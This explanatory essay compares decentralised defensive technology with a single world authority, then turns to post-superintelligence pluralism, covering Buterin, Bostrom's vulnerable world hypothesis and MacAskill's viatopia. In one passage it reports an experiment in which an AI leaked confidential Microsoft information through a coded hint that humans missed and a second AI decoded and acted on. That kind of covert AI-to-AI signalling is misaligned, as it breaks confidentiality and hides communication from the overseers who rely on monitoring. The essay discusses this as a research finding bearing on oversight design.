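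In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin claims that technology could give flat countries some of the advantages of mountains. He gives historical examples: mountains helped Switzerland keep its decentralised democracy and helped the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, stay out of reach of governments, while the open Eurasian steppes had the opposite effect. The ideal landscape makes voluntary trade easy and invasion difficult. Mountains alone do not produce liberty, since North Korea is also mountainous, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit.

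He sorts the technologies into four domains:

| Domain | Threat | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bombardment, invasion, broken supply chains | Missile defence, satellite internet, local production of essentials |
| Biological | Natural and engineered epidemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, fast open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, theft, sabotage | Security chips, software that isolates programs from each other, cryptographic proofs |
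| Information | Falsehood, scams, manipulation | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is more easily in the cyber domain than in the information domain. Nearly everyone recognises the person emptying someone else's account as a thief, but people disagree about which political claims are lies. Community Notes, the system that adds corrections to posts on X, deals with this disagreement by favouring notes that users on different political sides approve, so no official has to decide what is true.

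*d/acc* illustrates biological defence with a short story set in 2042. A dangerous virus appears, but filters already clean most indoor air, and pocket testers warn people when the virus is present. About 60 per cent of people follow the basic precautions, and the epidemic dies out. For example, if each infected person would otherwise infect three others, clean air might halve that to 1.5. If precautions then prevent 40 per cent of the remaining infections, the figure falls to 0.9, and each round of cases is smaller than the last. The epidemic can therefore end even if some people ignore the advice, and nobody has to be forced to follow it. The story is fiction, though, and was written around a virus that filters could handle.

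This shows why Buterin wants defence to replace much of policing. To punish attackers, a community has to agree on who they are and what they deserve, and he thinks decentralised groups are bad at that. He learned this partly from Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds projects around Ethereum. When some popular recipients caused controversy, he proposed letting people pay to reduce the money a project received, and many people hated the idea. Even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. Good defences leave the board with fewer decisions to make. Secure software means fewer hackers to chase across borders, as he explains in *My techno-optimism*, and quick vaccines mean less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. Likewise, C would worry less about what came out of D's laboratories if C's buildings could keep it out.

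Buterin accepts that the method has limits. Some technologies serve both attack and defence, and he does not want a world where everybody has to wear body armour. Defensive technology can also be hard to fund. A vaccine design that anyone can copy protects people who contributed nothing, and Buterin admits in *d/acc* that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder to use.

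One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding, which gives more weight to the number of a project's supporters than to their wealth. Under the basic formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that a hundred people give $1 each receives $10,000, while a project that one person gives $100 receives $100. The extra $9,900 has to come from a matching fund, so societies without a common treasury would still need a volunteer to supply it. Buterin adds that the method can become a popularity contest, in which useful but obscure projects get nothing.

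### A temporary brake on computing power

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defences might take half a century to build, whereas AI might match human abilities in three years and far exceed them three years later. In *d/acc*, he considers what regulation he would support if this were true.

He would begin by making the users, suppliers and developers of AI systems legally liable for harm the systems cause. He would also consider holding owners liable for any equipment that an AI system hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

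One version of the brake would work through chips:

1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant component in industrial AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, publish signatures that allow the hardware to keep running.
3. The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot switch off one country's computers and leave another's on.
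4. If any of the three withholds its signature, all the hardware stops.

Buterin likes the all-or-nothing design because he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

This concedes a good deal to the supporters of a guarantor. Somebody has to make every manufacturer fit the component and inspect the hardware for it, and each of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI by itself. This power is much narrower than UniGov's, since a signatory can only stop everyone at once and cannot give orders to a particular society. But a stop would hardly affect C, whereas A could lose the systems that run its farms and hospitals, so a signatory could extract major concessions from A by threatening to withhold its signature.

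Buterin calls both liability and the brake "temporary stopgaps". He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today in about five years, and the brake deliberately exempts laptops. It gives people time to build the defences. His longer-term answer, in *My techno-optimism*, is to join human minds ever more closely with AI, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading minds to computers, but few people in C would want that kind of protection.

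### Keeping one society from outgrowing the rest

Good defences would not stop one society from becoming far larger than its neighbours. In his December 2025 essay "Balance of power", Buterin blames economies of scale for the concentration of power. Suppose society A starts with twice the resources of society B, and twice the resources produce two and a half times the progress. A's lead will then grow every year, even if A never cheats or threatens anyone.

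He proposes two remedies. Forced diffusion means making whoever leads in a technology share it, so that others can catch up. Interoperability means making rival products work with a dominant company's, so that customers can replace one part without giving up the rest. B's engineers could pursue interoperability on their own, but forced diffusion requires someone with power over the leader. A government can force a company within its borders to share, but in a world without a central authority nobody can force A to.

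Buterin's own experience suggests that a balance takes constant work. *My techno-optimism* describes how the Ethereum community tried to prevent any one program from dominating its network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to under 45, but only because people deliberately reduced it. They also shared a commitment to decentralisation, which A and D do not. Although Buterin is the best-known advocate of doing without a central authority, he is less confident than some of his allies that a balance among many superintelligent AI systems would last. He worries that it would be inherently unstable, since the strongest system might improve itself so quickly that the rest could never catch up.

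### Civilisation as a superintelligence

The allies include the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of its online book *Gaming the Future*, starts from the claim that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it combines the knowledge of so many specialists and institutions that it solves problems none of them could solve alone. Civilisation also serves human interests to the extent that it runs on voluntary cooperation, because people enter a voluntary exchange only when they expect to gain by their own standards. The sensible course would then be to add AI systems to this network as specialists, instead of building one system to replace it.

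Each participant would be small compared with the whole, would have only the powers its work required, and would work with others who had an interest in catching it if it cheated. The argument has an obvious gap, since A and B can both benefit from an agreement that pollutes C's river. Still, members might uphold a framework without a ruler because an entity that depends on thousands of others for what it wants would lose a lot if cooperation broke down.

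The Foresight Institute also has a strong argument against trying to build a single dominant AI system, even a benevolent one. If one society's leaders believe that another will soon be able to take over the world, they have a reason to attack it now, perhaps with nuclear weapons, even if it means well or couldn't really take over. Trying to build a dominant AI to prevent war could therefore start one.

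Its models of order without a ruler are less convincing. One is seL4, a small operating-system core that lets many specialised programs cooperate under a few fixed rules. The core enforces those rules and none of the programs can override it, so seL4 is closer to Nozick's minimal authority than to a world without any central authority. Another model is the United States Constitution, which sets institutions against each other so that none becomes a tyrant. But those institutions are all parts of a government with courts and an army.

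Mutual monitoring also fails if the monitors collude. The Foresight Institute itself reports an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had negative inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. Asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers could not decode the remark, but a second AI system understood it and changed its investment advice. If A, B and C all relied on AI systems to watch one another, their governments would need a way to know what those systems were telling each other.

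### What stops society D

Supporters of this position expect D to stop attacking once it would lose more than it gains. Suppose D's leaders value C's land at 100 and would lose 60 by invading, so they invade. If C's defences raise that loss to 150, they will not invade, even though nobody has threatened to punish them. The same reasoning applies to an engineered disease that filters and vaccines would contain, provided that D's leaders weigh their losses and know what C's defences can do. C would have to decide whether an AI-free society may use defences that AI systems designed.

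If C's own defences are not enough, others may help. B has a reason to, since it would be next if C fell, and a defensive pact needs no permanent world army. AI agents that find partners, negotiate terms and check compliance might make such pacts easier to form. A's help is less certain, because the Foresight Institute's argument for upholding the framework applies to small societies that depend on the others, and A may not depend on any.

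The position offers much less to D's own people. Filters in C do nothing for a conscript in D who wants to leave, and there is no embassy where she could ask for a ticket. Defensive technology may make her situation worse, since anything that makes D harder to invade also protects its government from outsiders who would free her. Encrypted communication could help her learn about other places, and Buterin hopes in *Let a thousand societies bloom* that zones will admit people based on their work history or a recommendation, whatever passport they hold, but she would still have to get across D's border. Supporters can reply that a world authority strong enough to open D's border could also close everyone else's, but they have to give up the guaranteed exit that Alexander ranked above everything else.

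All of this depends on defence becoming cheap enough, soon enough, which Buterin does not claim will happen by itself. He says in *d/acc* that a world where attack has the advantage faces a constant risk of catastrophe or of a permanent protector. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is correct, and some future invention lets a few people devastate civilisation before anyone has a defence, a small faction in D would be enough to bring about either outcome.

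## One authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe

Safety arguments for a world authority go back at least to the atomic bomb. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes a 1945 speech to the House of Lords in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell pictured St Paul's and the British Museum as heaps of rubble. Russell thought making war rare was not enough, because "great and serious war has got to be abolished". Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), fears private individuals as much as the governments that worried Russell, and argues that a world with no authority able to stop both may not survive its own inventions.

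### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

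In Bostrom's main example, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have kept such a method secret, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot, and still have lost many more cities.

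The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make serious crimes virtually impossible, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
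- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's people dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The world of societies A to D has all three features, and Buterin would deliberately keep the second.

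### Four ways to be vulnerable

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. How easy an attack must be to count depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

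Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, each of the four societies would contain one such person, and a world of eight billion would contain 8,000. Police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight, who might ruin eight cities in one case and end civilisation in the other.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from powerful actors with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, submarines helped keep the peace because neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's missiles in a first strike. In the "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side attacks first destroys the other and survives. The two sides could then go to war even if both would have preferred peace, because each would risk destruction by waiting.

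In a Type-2b vulnerability, the small actions of many people add up to catastrophe, even without a powerful actor. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of three or four, though each driver or farmer adds almost nothing to the total. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population into an action that would ruin everyone if that many people took it.

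Finally, people might devastate civilisation by accident, a risk he calls Type-0. In his "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium. A central authority would offer little protection against such accidents, since by definition even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead.

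### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing that can reliably prevent the worst acts, and effective global governance. He thinks only the last two are general enough.

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is close to Buterin's defensive acceleration. But this mostly delays the danger. It cannot solve the problem if attack still has the advantage over defence once technology is fully mature, and nobody can know beforehand that defence will have the advantage in every domain.

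Changing people's motives would reduce the risk of catastrophe less than one might expect. Suppose the world contains 100,000 would-be destroyers, and that a new weapon might need anywhere from one to 100,000 of them to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number would prevent this only if the weapon needed more than 50,000 people, which has about a 6 per cent chance. Bostrom reasons similarly when he estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, might reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Milder attitudes would help more in a crisis between two superpowers, because only a few leaders would have to change.

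More specific measures fail in the hardest cases. Other scientists can rediscover a secret discovery, governments cannot restrict materials that are already in every home, and even certain punishment does not deter someone willing to die.

Neither preventive policing nor global governance would be enough on its own. A government that watched its citizens perfectly could still launch a first strike, and modern states' control over their populations has helped them fight the bloodiest wars in history. A global authority could ban the weapons for such a strike and inspect for them. But if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, the authority would also have to make every state police its own people. Bostrom compares a state that refused to do this, even out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

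### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. He gives it a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag". AI software interprets the recordings in real time. When it detects suspicious activity, an officer at a monitoring station examines the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and people monitor the officers for abuse.

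He calculates that if the system cost about US$140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption about how cheap cameras, storage and computing might become, and he does not break it down. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing crime.

C would have a special reason to object, because it has renounced advanced AI. Human officers could not watch a million people around the clock, so C would have to accept AI monitoring in every home, unless it decided that software for analyzing video did not count as advanced AI.

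Bostrom himself warns that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who believed they were always being recorded might also become blandly conventional, which would defeat much of the purpose of having different societies. He considers building the system and leaving it mostly unused until a threat appears, but calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone might later use the system to impose totalitarian rule.

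He still doubts that the world could safely wait for a clear threat. Someone might post instructions for a weapon online and leave governments only hours or days to react, but the system would take years to build. A carefully designed system begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a panic. To make abuse harder, the system might need permission from each of several independent parties to operate, and officials might see only the information they needed. He admits that whether these safeguards would work in practice needs more study.

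Some readers have taken this as a plan. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Bostrom's proposal as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and a commenter there objects that Bostrom discusses the dangers and gives no overall verdict. The commenter is right about the text. Bostrom concludes that the possibility of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance and global governance, in proportion to how likely the hypothesis is.

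### What counts as a singleton

An authority able to close both gaps would probably be a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom says a singleton must be secure against rivals and control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Nozick's minimal authority might not meet this definition, while UniGov comes close.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise left people alone, so discreetly that they hardly noticed it. It could also be a moral code that enforces itself because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Suppose a society gives up benefits worth 10 a year by following the code, but receives benefits worth 1 a year from each society that already follows it. Other societies then have a reason to join only once more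 than ten follow the code, provided that followers can detect cheating.

Under this broad definition, some of what Buterin's allies want might count as a singleton. If every society helped to enforce a ban on attack, and the ban was detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, the world would have a singleton without a world government. The disagreement would then be about whether the ban could bind a self-sufficient society like A, or restrain someone who wanted to destroy everyone.

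Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. It could stop arms races, prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, and keep the first group with a decisive technology from taking everything. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and that it might then last forever.

### Competition without war

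Bostrom's second argument would apply even if nobody ever attacked anyone. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines people who have copied their minds into computers and can duplicate themselves at will. To compete, they outsource arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives to specialised software. Those who keep doing these things themselves fall behind. The process could end in a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it.

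In a milder scenario the workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, art, love and play have survived until now partly because they were useful to our ancestors. Bostrom suggests that some of them advertised qualities that were hard to fake, and that future beings might hire an auditor to certify those qualities instead.

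He calls those who remain conscious and keep such activities "eudaemonic" agents. One society among many could try to protect them by taxing automation and subsidising human pursuits, but that would slow its growth. If societies A and B started with equal economies, and B grew by 2 per cent a year because of such a policy while A grew by 3 per cent without it, A's economy would be about 130 times the size of B's after 500 years. B might drop the policy long before then because its leaders foresaw this. A singleton could keep the policy because it would have no outside competitors.

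Markets might not protect these agents either. More efficient competitors could steal their property or buy laws that favoured theft. The agents' descendants could come to want other things. And if a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

Bostrom does not claim to know that competition leads to this outcome. The argument also depends on how much survival matters. If property rights held, C's people could in principle keep their valley forever while the rest of the universe filled with machines. Bostrom would still call this a disaster because of the lost opportunity, but someone in C who only wanted her way of life to last might be content.

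### No outside to flee to

Bostrom himself raises the most obvious objection, which is that if a singleton goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad with it. When one state ruins its economy, people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these remedies would work under a bad singleton. The law professor Ilya Somin makes emigration central in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), which the Cato Institute published. He supports globalisation but argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". People might still be able to move between societies, but they would remain under the same central authority.

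A single authority could do lasting harm without being malicious. A mistaken rule about AI or medicine might stay in force for centuries because no society could try an alternative and show that it worked better.

In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He acknowledged that this was guesswork, and warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophe could bring about something worse. In a 2005 Econlib post, he observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. But both could compare themselves with richer and freer countries, which a world regime could not do. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law and politics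 blog, put the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two well below 50 per cent even if a world government formed, but argued that a much smaller risk should still worry people.

In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) replies that anarchy has risks too. Weighing the two sets of risks depends heavily on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose, with invented figures, that an authority would cut the chance of devastation from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. It would be worth having only if permanent tyranny was less than about four times as bad as devastation. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is low enough that most people could survive and rebuild, whereas a permanent tyranny would also ruin the lives of everyone born later. On that threshold, many people would reject the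 authority. If the danger was extinction, they would have much more reason to accept it.

An authority this powerful would also be worth fighting over. If A offered to host it, D might attack before it was ready. The Foresight Institute fears an attempt to build a dominant AI for the same reason. Once the authority was established, any faction that seized it would control the world, and AI could make it easier to seize. Bostrom accepts that creating a singleton by force could be disastrous, but points out that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. If a technological race is going to produce a dominant power anyway, societies might do better to agree on one beforehand and share the benefits more equally. This is a good reply if the race really would have a single winner, but not if several powers could have remained in balance.

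The astronomer Milan Ćirković raises a different problem in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, where he argues that totalitarianism helps to create the people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after the scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Heavy surveillance might therefore produce some of the enemies it was built to catch. His evidence includes this fictional case, however, and Bostrom's arithmetic weakens the objection, because doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk only modestly.

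Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. A good map would greatly narrow the authority's job. But it would also be a catalogue of weapons, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information.

### One authority over weapons

The security argument supports only a narrow authority. Bostrom says it favours an authority that can suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and resolve disputes between states when those disputes would otherwise devastate civilisation. States would not have to cooperate on anything else. Such an authority would stop D from breeding a pathogen or invading C, but would leave religion, property, schooling and most uses of AI to each society. In an early mailing-list post, Bostrom suggested that a singleton might,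 for example, aim to let everyone pursue their own goals without coercion.

The version in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, which Ćirković discusses, goes further in protecting variety. People live in communities of their choice, each with its own permitted technologies. "Tech locks" keep a village of medieval clockmakers from acquiring later inventions. C would welcome such a lock, but whoever ran it would need to know about every technology and be able to block it anywhere.

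Even if the authority has a narrow mandate, its equipment could be used for other purposes, since a tag that can recognise someone growing a virus can also recognise someone holding a banned meeting. The permission system might help. If the monitors needed approval from any three of the four societies, neither D alone could block an inspection nor A alone order one, although A, B and D could still combine against C. A less intrusive authority might concentrate on particular dangers, for instance by letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Bostrom recommends starting with measures like this, but warns that they cover only some of the possible black balls.

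The security argument also doesn't guarantee that the authority will respect plurality. Bostrom says a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, as far as the hypothesis is concerned. Anyone who wants consent, elections or a right to leave has to argue for them on other grounds.

His evolutionary argument would require the authority to do much more. It would have to tax A's automation, subsidise less productive ways of life and perhaps ban some kinds of AI altogether. Those policies could allow C to survive, and its members might be grateful. But the officials who set the taxes would have to decide which activities make life worth living, a question Nozick wanted to leave to the communities.

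## Plurality as a permanent ideal or as a stage on the way

MacAskill doubts that anyone today could tell a guarantor's officials which activities make life worth living. He wants humanity to put off such decisions until it can make them well, and to let many moral views flourish in the meantime. Nozick, by contrast, would keep many societies permanently, as would the liberal pluralists in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, who object to anyone imposing a way of life, however good.

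The two sides would agree about most of what happens among societies A to D, and both would stop D from invading C. They might disagree if A sent machines to settle distant galaxies. A permanent pluralist would have little reason to object, because A would be attacking nobody, but someone who wanted to keep options open would see A using up most of them. They might also disagree if C taught its children never to question its way of life. A permanent pluralist could tolerate that as long as the children could leave later, while someone who valued many societies as a way of learning would worry that C had stopped learning. And if nearly everyone decided after two centuries of debate that C's way of life was a mistake, a permanent pluralist would say that C still had a right to continue, because that right had never depended on the debate.

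### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill explains viatopia in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but can see that a good education will keep her options open. He argues against designing an ideal society now, because earlier generations were confident in utopias that their descendants found appalling. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time isn't enough. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at everything, would bring many huge problems at once. People would have to choose, for example, between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

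The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill seeks an equivalent for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would add conditions that help a society change course, such as institutions in which better arguments tend to win.

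MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The definition does not require plurality, or even safety. A society with a 60 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 40 per cent chance of extinction would qualify, and so would a dictatorship that was likely enough to get things right. He leaves room for people who think that a dictator's seizure of power would spoil whatever came afterwards. But on his view, the case for many societies depends on a prediction that they will lead to a good outcome.

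MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted an older proposal called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill once thought this might be worth many centuries. He now treats it as only one possible viatopia, and thinks it might not take long if AI systems did much of the thinking. He says Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago could be viatopias too. In his own similar idea, a "morally exploratory world", people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. The same set of societies could therefore be a permanent arrangement in Nozick's view and a way to find the best societies in MacAskill's.

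*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* identifies a serious problem with waiting for a long reflection. Making the world safe enough for one would probably require large and irreversible decisions about global government, AI and space, the very decisions people were supposed to reflect on first. Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over.

### A narrow target

In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) explains why he thinks so much depends on later choices. He believes humanity has a better than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century but, if it does, will probably achieve less than a tenth of what it could. If the figures were exactly 80 per cent and a tenth, removing every threat to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 per cent.

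*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defends the low estimate by imagining a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live in peace, can do almost anything that harms nobody, and choose among many groups and cultures. People who favor a world of many societies hope for something very like this. The essay argues that such a world could still lose most of its potential value through a mistake its inhabitants never noticed. They might stay in one solar system when a galaxy of flourishing lives would have been billions of times better, or treat conscious software as property. They might also fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships and know nothing, which would be splendid if only experience matters but nearly worthless if a good life also needs friendship and knowledge.

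Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. With ten factors, a society that got each of them 90 per cent right would achieve only about 35 per cent of the possible value, and a society that got even one completely wrong would achieve none of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define such percentages by gambles. Saying that the common-sense utopia has less than half the value of a near-best future means that an even chance of that future or extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious. Many people would refuse the gamble, and could reasonably take their refusal as evidence that the common-sense utopia is worth more than half as much as a near-best future. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that even a tiny fraction of the best future could be a wonderful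 world to live in.

If the target is narrow, a single authority would probably miss it, which is a good reason not to create one. But free societies would probably miss it too, because the common-sense utopia has freedom, wealth and variety and could still miss it. Plurality would then be valuable mainly because people in one of the societies might find the right values, and it would matter how much of the world those people could influence.

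### Ten societies, one with the right values

Suppose ten societies divide all resources equally and permanently. One has the right values, and the other nine produce nothing of value but do no harm.

If value rises in proportion to resources, the ten societies achieve a tenth of what was possible. Total utilitarians, who add up everyone's wellbeing, think roughly this way, so for them a second galaxy of flourishing lives is worth as much as the first. If value rises with the square root of resources, the societies achieve about 32 per cent (the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32). Each addition then matters less than the one before, and doubling the value takes four times the resources. Someone who mainly wants good ways of life to exist somewhere and continue might accept this assumption.

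Suppose that one authority controls everything and has a one-in-ten chance of holding the right values. It achieves everything or nothing, so its expected value is 10 per cent of the maximum, whether value is proportional to resources or to their square root. In the first case, the ten societies do no better. In the second, they do about three times as well, and the authority would need a 32 per cent chance of being right to match them. Dividing the world is therefore a better bet only for people who think that the first resources add more value than later ones.

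Neither version of the ten-society world reaches MacAskill's 50 per cent threshold if the shares never change. The society with the right values would need half of all resources in the proportional case and a quarter in the square-root case, so it would have to persuade the others or trade with them. The world's value also depends on whether the other nine societies do harm. If each did harm equal to 4 per cent of the best possible value, the total harm would be 36 per cent, and the world as a whole would be slightly worse than nothing even in the square-root case.

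### If there are moral truths, and if there are none

People mean different things by "right values." Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Antirealists deny this, but they can still use the phrase for the values they would hold after ideal reflection. This disagreement in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, affects how long plurality would be useful.

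If there are moral truths that reflection would reveal, having many societies would be a way of searching for them, and the search might end. Even a global dictator might do well if he reflected carefully and acted on what he learned. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read drafts believed this. They doubt it, because the truth might strike most people as alien. If moral beliefs always motivate action, people who don't want to change will have a reason to avoid learning the truth, and if such beliefs don't always motivate action, people may learn the truth and carry on as before. Superintelligent advisers might not help much, since politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. Moral realism therefore weakens the case for permanent plurality but still supports plurality during the search,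 because a dictator who avoided the truth would lead everyone else away from it too.

According to Forethought's essay, there is little reason to expect people to agree, even after long reflection, if there are no moral truths. Small differences between their values could grow as they reflect, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two utilitarians who cared only about pleasure would have to agree on which experiences were most pleasant and what kinds of brain could have them. Without moral truths, each of the ten societies in the example would be the right one by its own standards, and dividing the world would be a settlement among people who were never going to agree.

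That would not mean everyone had to respect the settlement. If A could take everything, an antirealist could not say that A's leaders had overlooked a moral fact. Anyone who wanted to restrain those leaders would have to appeal to something the leaders already cared about, such as liberty or the risk of losing a war.

The ten-society calculation is a good starting point for people who are unsure. Someone who gives ten moral views an equal chance of being right faces much the same choice as in that calculation, between dividing the world among the views and giving all of it to one. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* adds two arguments for dividing it. If an institution or an AI system claimed to have found the correct values, nobody would have a reliable way to check. And waiting only takes time, whereas nobody could undo the spread of the wrong values across the universe. But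 the survey also notes that waiting could be the mistake if humans were quickly losing influence over events, since they might not get a later chance to choose.

People who are unsure also learn more from several societies if those societies reach their conclusions independently. Ten societies that all consulted one AI adviser might agree only because the adviser had steered them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should help people flourish but leave each person and community to choose the goals. It recommends many legitimate centres of oversight, not one "moral chokepoint". The paper is a research agenda and has yet to show that widely used systems can help people reflect without pushing them towards the same answers.

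### Trade between value systems

People who never agree can still trade. In Forethought's essay, a collector badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a small share of the world's wealth, because the other owners care less about them than he does. Moral trade works the same way. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes a similar case to people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, and recommends moral tolerance, democracy and global governance as ways to encourage such bargains.

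*Stratified Utopia* applies this idea to the whole universe. Most people's ordinary values concern family, friends and familiar places, and can be satisfied near Earth. Other values, such as maximising total wellbeing, depend on scale, and the resources of distant galaxies could help satisfy them. If resources were divided this way, both kinds of value might be about 99 per cent satisfied. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the result as a series of shells around the Earth, with recognisably human life in the inner ones and stranger projects further out.

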